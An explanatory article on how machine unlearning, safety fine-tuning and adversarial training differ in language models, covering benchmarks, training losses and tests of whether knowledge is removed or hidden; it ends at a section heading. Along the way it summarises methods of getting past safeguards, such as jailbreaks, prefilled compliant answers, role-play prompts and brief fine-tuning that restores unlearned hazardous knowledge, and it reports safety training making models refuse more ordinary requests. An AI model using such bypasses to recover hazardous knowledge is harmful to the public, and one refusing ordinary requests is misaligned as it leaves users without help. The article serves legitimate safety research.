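# How machine unlearning relates to adversarial training and safety fine-tuning in language models

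## What unlearning, safety fine-tuning and adversarial training aim at

Machine unlearning, safety fine-tuning and adversarial training are three kinds of further training that developers apply to a language model when it knows or does something they do not want. They share many methods, and researchers often try them on the same problem, but they have different aims. For example, a model may be able to answer expert questions about dangerous biology because its training text included papers on the subject. Safety fine-tuning trains the model to decline those questions. In adversarial training, developers look for wordings that still draw out an answer and train the model to decline those too. Unlearning aims to make the model unable to answer, so that a user who talks it out of refusing still gets nothing useful.

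### Training, refusing and attacking

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which it uses to assign a probability to each possible next word in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of words, most of them from the internet. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next word. Fine-tuning continues this process on a far smaller set of texts that developers choose for a purpose, such as examples of helpful answers. As the model processes a text, it computes activations, the numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. Some unlearning methods, and some attacks on them, operate on the activations rather than on the text.

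The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over a great many weights that are also used for other facts, so changing one piece can disturb the rest. A developer therefore cannot look up dangerous biology knowledge and delete it like a row in a database.

The usual safeguard is safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with good answers. But people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays, and others are strings of odd characters that a search program found. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through a company's interface, so attackers rely mostly on prompts, although some companies also let customers fine-tune their models. Anyone can download the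 weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can also read its activations, edit its weights and train it further.

Adversarial training responds to jailbreaks by running the attack during training. Its standard form is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model, $x$ for a prompt from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for the response the developer wants (for the biology question, a refusal) and $\ell$ for the loss. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every change to the prompt that the attacker may make. The inner maximization finds the change $a$ that pushes the model furthest from the wanted response. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. The method was developed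 on images, where $a$ adds a small disturbance to the pixels. With prompts, the attacker has to search through combinations of words, and nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so developers use the strongest attack they find.

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning uses the same formula, except that the attacker cannot change anything. Neither version measures what the weights contain. A model that retains all of the dangerous biology knowledge gets a perfect score if it refuses under every change in $\mathcal{A}$, and a change outside $\mathcal{A}$ may still elicit that knowledge.

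### Unlearning as deletion

Unlearning began with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that many computer scientists take this right to cover models trained on the data, though that reading remains open to debate. Scrapping a model because one person withdrew their records seems disproportionate, and training a new one for each request would cost far too much. So researchers asked whether a company could instead remove all influence of those records from its existing model.

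Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, set out the requirement formally. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part of $D$ whose influence has to go. What is left, $R = D\setminus F$, is the retain set. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and the same data can yield many slightly different models. Let $\Theta_R$ be a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone. This is the retrained reference. Let $\Theta'$ be what the unlearning procedure makes out of the original model. Unlearning is exact if

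$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the probability distribution over the models that could result. Any given model must be just as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining.

Hardly anyone expects to meet that standard with a large language model, and most work asks only for closeness, $\text{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R))\le\tau$, for some measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. The distance can compare weights, or it can compare behaviour over a set of prompts. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

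$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. With both at zero the definition is exact again.

Shankar and colleagues describe an exact unlearning method called SISA training, which splits the data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that deleting data means redoing only some of the training. They judge the overhead prohibitive for large language models. Bogen and colleagues add that developers have to set up such a scheme before training starts, so they can't add it to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B.

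Under the retraining definition, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to state a fact in the forget set if that fact also appears elsewhere in the data, because the retrained reference could state it too. Bogen and colleagues point out that even without a second copy, a model could produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. A model that refuses every question about the deleted material does not meet the definition, because the reference would answer and get some questions partly right. Yoon and colleagues add that unlearning can require a model to lose general ability. Suppose a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another firm's model, and the company's model becomes better at mathematics in general. To unlearn that data, the model has to return to the reference's level of mathematical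 ability, and refusing to repeat the borrowed solutions would not be enough.

Meeting the definition may do little to reduce the danger from a model's knowledge of biology. A developer could specify a hundred papers and unlearn them exactly, yet the model could remain about as dangerous as before because it could answer most of the same questions from textbooks and related papers in the retain set.

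### Unlearning as the loss of a capability

Researchers on hazardous capabilities instead want to remove knowledge or behaviour that a corpus illustrates but does not fully define. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a system that no longer exhibits or retains such knowledge or behaviour and performs as it did before on unrelated tasks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) likewise want to remove a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge using limited samples. Their forget set for biology is a collection of research papers they gathered, and their method does not require evidence that the model learned from those papers. The retain set also has a different meaning in their experiments, where it is ordinary Wikipedia text that stands in for everything the model should keep.

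It is hard to define exactly what unlearning should remove. Li and colleagues warn that a badly specified target makes unlearning delete too much or too little, and in biology much of the knowledge is useful to both medicine and attackers. Barez and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a model may rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless knowledge that it kept. If so, even a complete list of dangerous documents would not fully define the capability.

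Deletion in the original sense takes the forget set as given, but in practice somebody has to choose it, which can be difficult even for copyright requests. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and Allouah (2026) studied requests that a model stop reproducing particular songs and books, where the person asking doesn't know which quotations and near-copies in a trillion-word corpus the model draws on. When they assembled the forget set by matching words or exact strings, the model often kept reproducing the text. A selection procedure that took the evaluation into account stopped the requested passages almost completely, but it also damaged content that nobody had asked to remove and, in some models, general ability.

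### WMDP and MMLU

The standard measure for the capability sense is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its 3,668 questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Unlearning papers mostly use the 1,273 questions on biology and the 1,987 on cybersecurity (counts from Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*). The remaining 408 are on chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

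Publishing questions that directly test weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous, so the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark asks about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions and removed any that the experts among them flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues then used 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track the more sensitive ones, but weaker evidence about real danger, since both sets came from the same writing process and test recall in the same format. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that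 one with a high score may still lack the reasoning to use what it knows.

Papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 tasks, to check whether a model keeps its general ability. The goal is a WMDP score near 25% and an almost unchanged MMLU score. With an early form of Li and colleagues' own method, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the WMDP biology questions but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. However, the MMLU average hid sharp drops in accuracy on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, which legitimate researchers in those fields would be the first to notice.

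Łucki and colleagues score multiple-choice questions by taking whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what it would have said to a user. This keeps a refusal from being mistaken for ignorance, which is an advantage over testing the model in conversation. The score can still miss knowledge, since a model can hold an answer in its weights and fail to rank it first.

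### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion, where, they argue, the data determine both the target and the standard of success. In capability removal, both depend on someone's policy, and the boundary of what to remove can be unclear. Forgetting how to make bombs might or might not extend to the chemistry behind them. A model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France might still be allowed to say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. A request to forget Stephen King might concern his life, his novels or the films based on them. Even with a clear boundary, they say, the objective would concern what the model should and should not do, which comparison with a retrained model does not test.

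Yoon and colleagues also think that using the name "unlearning" for several different goals has harmed evaluation, which is the stronger half of their case. TOFU, an early benchmark, compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference model. Several later papers kept TOFU's questions but dropped the reference, and counted failure to reproduce the answers as success. WMDP never had a reference, and Yoon and colleagues classify it as a measure of capability suppression. Under such scoring, a method that only blocks answers does at least as well as one that undoes the influence of the data, so researchers who optimise for the score will drift towards blocking. They suggest names such as suppression, obfuscation, editing and alignment for goals other than undoing that influence.

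The case for using "unlearning" in the wider sense starts with the weakness of refusals, which jailbreaks can bypass. Li and colleagues turned to unlearning for this reason, wanting a model that would lack the targeted knowledge even after a successful jailbreak. Calling that goal "suppression" or "alignment" would name it after the weakness they wanted to avoid. Unlearning in this capability sense can also be judged by more than a model's replies to a fixed list of prompts. Łucki and colleagues offer a stricter criterion, under which unlearning for safety has failed if there is any way to recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data that carry little or no information about the target. This criterion doesn't involve comparison with a retrained model, but it strictly limits what the weights may hold, so it doesn't fit clearly into a division between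 deletion and control of outputs.

Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model. They argue that a definition can be valid even when it can't be met in practice, and that a paper can use a declared substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set. They grant that not answering is often enough when exposure is the only risk. They also consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence.

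*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction as Yoon and colleagues but swaps the names. It uses "untraining" for removing the effect of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing the influence of the whole sub-distribution those examples came from. Under these definitions, a privacy request, which is Yoon and colleagues' central example of unlearning, doesn't count as unlearning. Since the two proposals differ mainly in vocabulary, the label seems to be the least important part of the disagreement. It is more useful to ask what a given paper's unlearned model is supposed to resemble and whether anyone tested that it does.

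### Suppression and removal

Under either definition, unlearning may remove knowledge or behaviour from a model or only suppress it. Suppressed material no longer appears in ordinary use, but the weights still hold it. If the material has been removed, the weights no longer hold it, and no test can bring it back without teaching it again. Refusal training is designed to suppress knowledge or behaviour. Unlearning for safety aims at removal, and whether a method achieves this has to be tested. Łucki and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the unlearning methods they tested had largely hidden the hazardous knowledge without erasing it.

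Bogen and colleagues use the same two words slightly differently. They use "removal" to mean keeping chosen data out of training and "suppression" to mean limiting a model's outputs. They mainly argue that neither can substitute for the other, because suppressing an output leaves the information in the weights, and a model that never saw the data may still generalise to something similar. They add that even after complete removal, a user can put the missing knowledge into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it.

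Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, only the outputs change. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set. They argue that suppression can be enough against someone who tries to extract copyrighted text through ordinary prompts, but that hazardous knowledge and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the prompt) require true forgetting. They surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found no method that reliably achieves it. The three levels are useful, but Shankar and colleagues also describe true forgetting as the absence of the target knowledge from the weights, which is a different condition. A model retrained without a forget set on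 hazardous biology could still learn that biology if the retain set teaches it.

### Keeping a model safe after release

All of these goals describe a model when its developer finishes with it. Later fine-tuning, whether by a customer with a harmless purpose or by an attacker, can change the weights and may remove a safeguard that holds against every known jailbreak. The adversarial training formula doesn't cover this case, because its attacker can change only prompts, not weights.

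Exact unlearning gives no head start to someone who tries to restore the deleted data by fine-tuning. If the unlearned model and the retrained reference follow the same distribution, they still do after anyone fine-tunes both in the same way. Similar answers to prompts don't guarantee this. Two models can answer alike and then differ after a little more training, because one retained information that the other never learned.

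Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for closed models, whose provider can apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. They said they had not addressed relearning in models with public weights. Łucki and colleagues studied that setting and found that a small amount of later fine-tuning, on text unrelated to the hazardous material, restored most of the lost accuracy, both in models with unlearning and in a model with refusal training. They accept that further training can always teach a model the subject again, but the result counted against the methods because so little fine-tuning was needed and the text did not contain the answers.

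Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much later fine-tuning, or other change to the weights, a safeguard can withstand. The provider of a closed model can compensate for a lack of tamper resistance by controlling who trains the model and what happens afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once someone downloads the weights.

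## How the training objectives for forgetting and for refusing work

Developers build each of these goals into a model by choosing a loss. In nearly every method for forgetting or refusing, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;F)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;R).$$

The forget term changes the model's behaviour on the forget set $F$, the retain term keeps its behaviour steady on the retain set $R$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In safety fine-tuning, harmful requests replace the forget set and ordinary requests replace the retain set. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

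Methods differ much more in their forget terms than in their retain terms. The retain term is usually the ordinary prediction loss on $R$, or a penalty for deviating from the original model's outputs or activations. In the formulas, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability in the original model.

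### Refusal by supervised examples

The plainest way to train a refusal is to write one. The developer pairs each unwanted prompt with a substitute answer $\tilde y$, such as "I can't help with that", and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

One objective trains the model to give a chosen substitute answer, using the same loss as pretraining. In unlearning papers, the substitute is usually "I don't know". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes a version that pairs each forget-set question with a random phrase from a bank of such replies.

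The gradient raises the probability of the substitute response, word by word. The original answer $y$ does not appear in the loss, so its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Nothing in the loss makes the true answer less likely than false ones, so a model can learn to refuse perfectly and still rank the true answer above all of them.

A model trained this way can still comply with a harmful request if someone gets it past the first few words of its answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with refusal training. It complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 84.9% when given the opening words of a compliant answer. These figures reflect all of the model's refusal training, so they don't isolate the effect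 of this one loss.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Negative Preference Optimization*, that models trained towards "I don't know" tended to give that reply to commonsense questions as well. In a small classification experiment, all the methods they compared came close to the retrained reference on the forget set except training towards a substitute answer, which in that experiment was a coin flip. This method trains the model to give a fixed substitute, which may differ from what the retrained reference would answer.

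### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a good answer and a bad one together. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from reinforcement learning from human feedback as a shorter way to train models on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to a prompt, and a second network learns from their choices to give each answer a reward $r(x,y)$. The language model then trains to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_0$.

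The best model under that trade-off has a known form: it multiplies $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{(a term that depends only on } x).$$

A standard model of human choice puts the probability that raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the term in $x$ cancels and the reward network becomes unnecessary. What remains is a loss on the language model alone:

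$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

For safety, $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer. Each training step makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The step is large while the model favours the harmful answer and shrinks towards zero as the model favours the refusal more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

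Unlike supervised refusal training, DPO directly penalizes the unwanted answer. But its loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios for the refusal and the unwanted answer. A model can widen this gap mostly by making the refusal more likely, and once the gap is wide, the gradient shrinks even if the model can still say a lot about the subject. In unlearning experiments that used "I don't know" as the preferred answer, Zhang and colleagues found that the model claimed ignorance too often, as it did with supervised examples.

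### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent dispenses with the substitute answer. It takes the pretraining loss on the forget set and pushes it up instead of down, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The only input is the text to forget, $F$. The idea is that training on $F$ moved the weights in one direction, so moving them in the opposite direction should roughly undo that training.

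Unlike ordinary training, gradient ascent does not slow down by itself. A network gives every possible next word a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct word has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that word's score is $1-p$. In pretraining this gradient shrinks as $p$ rises towards 1, but in ascent it grows towards its maximum as $p$ falls towards 0, so training keeps pushing hard on words the model has already unlearned. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the damage to the same feature. They write the gradient as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, where the factor $1/p$ puts most of the weight on the words that are already least likely. They propose multiplying each word's term by a power of its own probability, which works much like stopping training early.

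Both groups measured the damage from gradient ascent on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Wang and colleagues ran ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps and estimated at each step how much the update would change the loss on the forget set and on other text. The harm to other text was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and sometimes larger. It was greatest in the early layers, where they believe general knowledge is stored. Zhang and colleagues found that ascent alone soon reduced the model's general ability to zero and turned its answers into gibberish.

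The usual repair is gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In Shankar and colleagues' formulation, $c=0$ gives gradient ascent alone, $c=1$ gives only training on the retain set, and the standard version uses $c=1/2$.

Gradient difference only partly protects the model's general ability. The retain loss can't fall below zero, but the ascent term can fall without limit, so training can always lower the total further by damaging performance on the forget set and whatever shares weights with it. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) accordingly finds that gradient difference protects general ability less well late in training. The survey *SoK* (2025) explains that the two gradients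 can also conflict, because a step that improves one term may undo progress on the other. The variant NGDiff normalizes the two gradients before combining them and adjusts the step size automatically. Shankar and colleagues report that on TOFU it kept 40% more general ability than standard gradient difference, with comparable forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent collapsed even with a retain term. When forgetting 1% of the authors, results peaked at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer could stop training at the peak, but its timing varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

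### From DPO to NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) came out of the search for a gentler ascent. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a forget set looks like preference data with half of it missing, because every example supplies a bad answer and none supplies a good one. So they took the DPO loss and deleted the term for the preferred answer. With $y$ as the forget-set answer and a constant in front for convenience, this leaves

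$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the likelihood of the forget answer relative to its starting value. It equals 1 before unlearning and falls from there.

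When $\beta$ is very small, NPO turns into gradient ascent. In that case $\rho^\beta=e^{\beta\log\rho}$ is close to $1+\beta\log\rho$, and $\log(2+\beta\log\rho)$ is close to $\log 2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\log\rho$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho^\beta\big)\;\approx\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

The first and last terms do not depend on $\theta$, so training ignores them. The middle term is the gradient ascent loss.

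For larger $\beta$, differentiating the NPO loss gives the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_F\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}.$$

*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) therefore describes NPO as weighted gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.1$, the numbers for a single forget-set answer are:

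| Likelihood relative to the start | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO | Change in ascent loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13.9 |
| one thousandth | 1 | 0.67 | −6.9 | 8.1 |
| one ten-billionth | 1 | 0.18 | −23.0 | 1.9 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because the likelihood of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. A twenty-word answer reaches that point when each word's probability drops to about a third of its former value. NPO then pushes on the answer at less than a fifth of its original strength, and the loss can fall by only another 1.9 before reaching its floor of zero. Gradient ascent still pushes at full strength, and its loss has no floor.

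The fading weight slows the collapse because further training against an answer the model has already forgotten disturbs other knowledge stored in the same parameters. As forgotten answers drop out, the retain term and the answers the model still knows make up more of each update. Zhang and colleagues proved in a simplified setting (logistic regression with forget examples that hardly overlap) that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

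Their TOFU experiments support this. They compared the unlearned model's answer probabilities with those of the retrained reference and counted unlearning as meaningful if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.05. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a heavier retain term, it also passed at 50% and 90%. However, a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and the model had learned these fictional facts in a short fine-tuning run. Knowledge from pretraining, which appears in many documents, may well be harder to remove.

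A stronger retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the model's sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as the retrained reference does. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* also treats a retain term as necessary for NPO to work well.

The same fading weight can also make NPO's forgetting too weak. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticizes NPO for this weakness, which can leave unwanted knowledge in place, and for not specifying how far the forgetting should reach. Raising $\beta$ makes training more stable but halts the forgetting earlier, while lowering it moves NPO back towards plain gradient ascent.

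### RMU and circuit breakers

All the losses so far depend on the words that come out of the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers act on its activations instead. In the notation below, $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer as the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the same vector in the original model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}&=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2 &&+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|_2^2\\[4pt]
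\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}}&=a_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\big) &&+\;b_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|_2
\end{aligned}
$$

The second terms are almost identical, and both penalize any change in the activations on text the model should handle as before. The first terms both push activations on unwanted text away from their original values, but differ in where they push them.

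In RMU, $u$ is a random vector of length 1, drawn once before training, and $c$ is a fixed number that scales it. When the first term reaches zero, every passage in the forget set produces the same activations at that layer, so the later layers have little information for predicting a sensible next word. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the model's word scores partly random, which lowers its confidence and produces wrong or nonsensical answers. The derivation assumes that unlearning has already succeeded at the chosen layer and approximates the later layers as linear, so it is better for explaining why the model produces nonsense than for predicting how much it will produce.

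In the early form of the method, Li and colleagues used a direction computed from two prompts instead of a random vector. One prompt told the model it was a novice at a subject, and the other told it that it was an expert. They took the difference between the activations for the two prompts and pushed forget-set activations in that direction. They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which reduced the computation enough to make unlearning practical for a model with 34 billion weights.

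RMU needs only text on the subject, not questions, answers or refusals. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues used passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. They also collected harmless biology and security texts as retain sets, but Wikipedia text worked better because training on a retain set too similar to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge. Using Wikipedia helps explain the drop in accuracy on virology and computer security, since the retain set did not train the model to keep its knowledge of those subjects.

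RMU is sensitive to the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues show that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are longer than the target vector $c\,u$, which makes the method less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the scale $c$ according to the length of the activations and works at most layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU pushes activations without regard to which features it disturbs, although wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap in the activations. RMU also doesn't train the model to give a particular response in place of the lost answer, as *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* points out.

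Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as a safety method, an alternative to refusal training and adversarial training. They describe it as an extension of RMU, and Zou, Phan and Dan Hendrycks worked on both methods. The first term of the loss uses the cosine between the new activations and the original ones, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum of the cosine and zero means the term stops pushing the activations apart once they reach a right angle. The coefficient $a_t$ starts high and falls during training while $b_t$ rises from zero, so the model first learns to interrupt harmful output and then recovers its ordinary behaviour.

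Circuit breakers train a harmful passage's activations to be at a right angle to the original ones, which is a looser target than RMU's single vector. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a vast number of directions meet this requirement, and two harmful passages may end up with different activations. When RMU's loss is at its minimum, all forget-set passages have the same activations at the chosen layer, while circuit breakers need only make the activations useless to the layers that previously relied on them. Neither loss requires removing the facts from the weights, which is one reason later fine-tuning can undo RMU.

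The forget data also differ. Zou and colleagues had a model without safeguards write harmful requests and answers. For a model that already refuses, they recommend dropping the request and keeping the harmful answer, because the request would otherwise trigger a refusal instead of the activations they wanted to redirect. They also put refusals in the retain set so that the finished model would refuse first, and its output would break down only if someone got past the refusal.

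Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, slipped only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, but refusals of 500 ordinary requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection was strongest for kinds of harm that resembled the training data. The robustness figures were too optimistic for at least one class of attack. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to a white-box attack that Zou and colleagues had used, and the modified attack succeeded every time.

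Zou and colleagues also tried the RMU loss in their setup, and it failed to converge. They used a target vector of length 1 at layers 10 and 20, so the cause may be the problem Dang and colleagues describe, in which the activations are too long for the target. The result is therefore weak evidence against RMU with a well-scaled target.

### What the objectives share and where they differ

| Method | Where the forget term pushes the model | Where the loss applies | Data for the forget term |
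|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusal | towards a written refusal | output words | prompts with refusals |
| DPO | towards the refusal, away from the bad answer | output words | prompts with both answers |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference | away from the forget text, without limit | output words | the text itself |
| NPO | away from the forget text, with fading force | output words | the text itself, and the original model's probabilities for it |
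| RMU | towards one random vector | activations at one layer | text on the subject |
| Circuit breakers | to a right angle with the original activations | activations at two layers | harmful answers |

Yoon and colleagues group the methods similarly, classing gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and both "I don't know" training and DPO towards refusals as behavioural refusal. These groups do not match the division between unlearning and safety methods. NPO is an unlearning method made from half of a preference-training loss, and circuit breakers are a safety method made from an unlearning loss.

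All six objectives average their loss over a fixed collection of texts. None includes the inner maximization of adversarial training, although a developer can add an attacker to any of them. The choice of data matters as much as the formula, since a model trained with circuit breakers on cybercrime alone gains less protection against other kinds of harmful requests than one trained on a broad range of illegal activities.

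The retrained reference does not appear in any of the losses either, and it would not minimize their forget terms. A model that was never trained on a set of biology papers would assign their sentences a modest probability, not the near-zero probability that gradient ascent and NPO aim for. Its activations on such text would be neither random nor orthogonal to any particular vector. Minimizing the forget term can therefore move a model further from the reference.

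## How tests tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

A low score on questions about the forget set can mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, only suppressed it, or broke the model altogether. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that answered by repeating "always" after gradient ascent, and anyone who scored only the forget questions would count that as success. In another example from the paper, the question asked which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's reply still contained the word "English".

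The score also depends on how the tester asks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to claim ignorance of 30 well-known people. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.79 to 0.46, but telling the model to play an obedient assistant raised it to 0.81. Their tests recovered much less from a model that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors with NPO. Its overlap was 0.73 before unlearning, and none of the tests raised it above about 0.30 afterward.

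A failed prompt attack doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because the next prompt may work. RMU resisted many automated attacks but failed against jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Shankar and colleagues conclude that TOFU, WMDP and two other common benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify removal. Testing for removal requires examining what information the weights still contain.

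### When weights hold nothing about an answer

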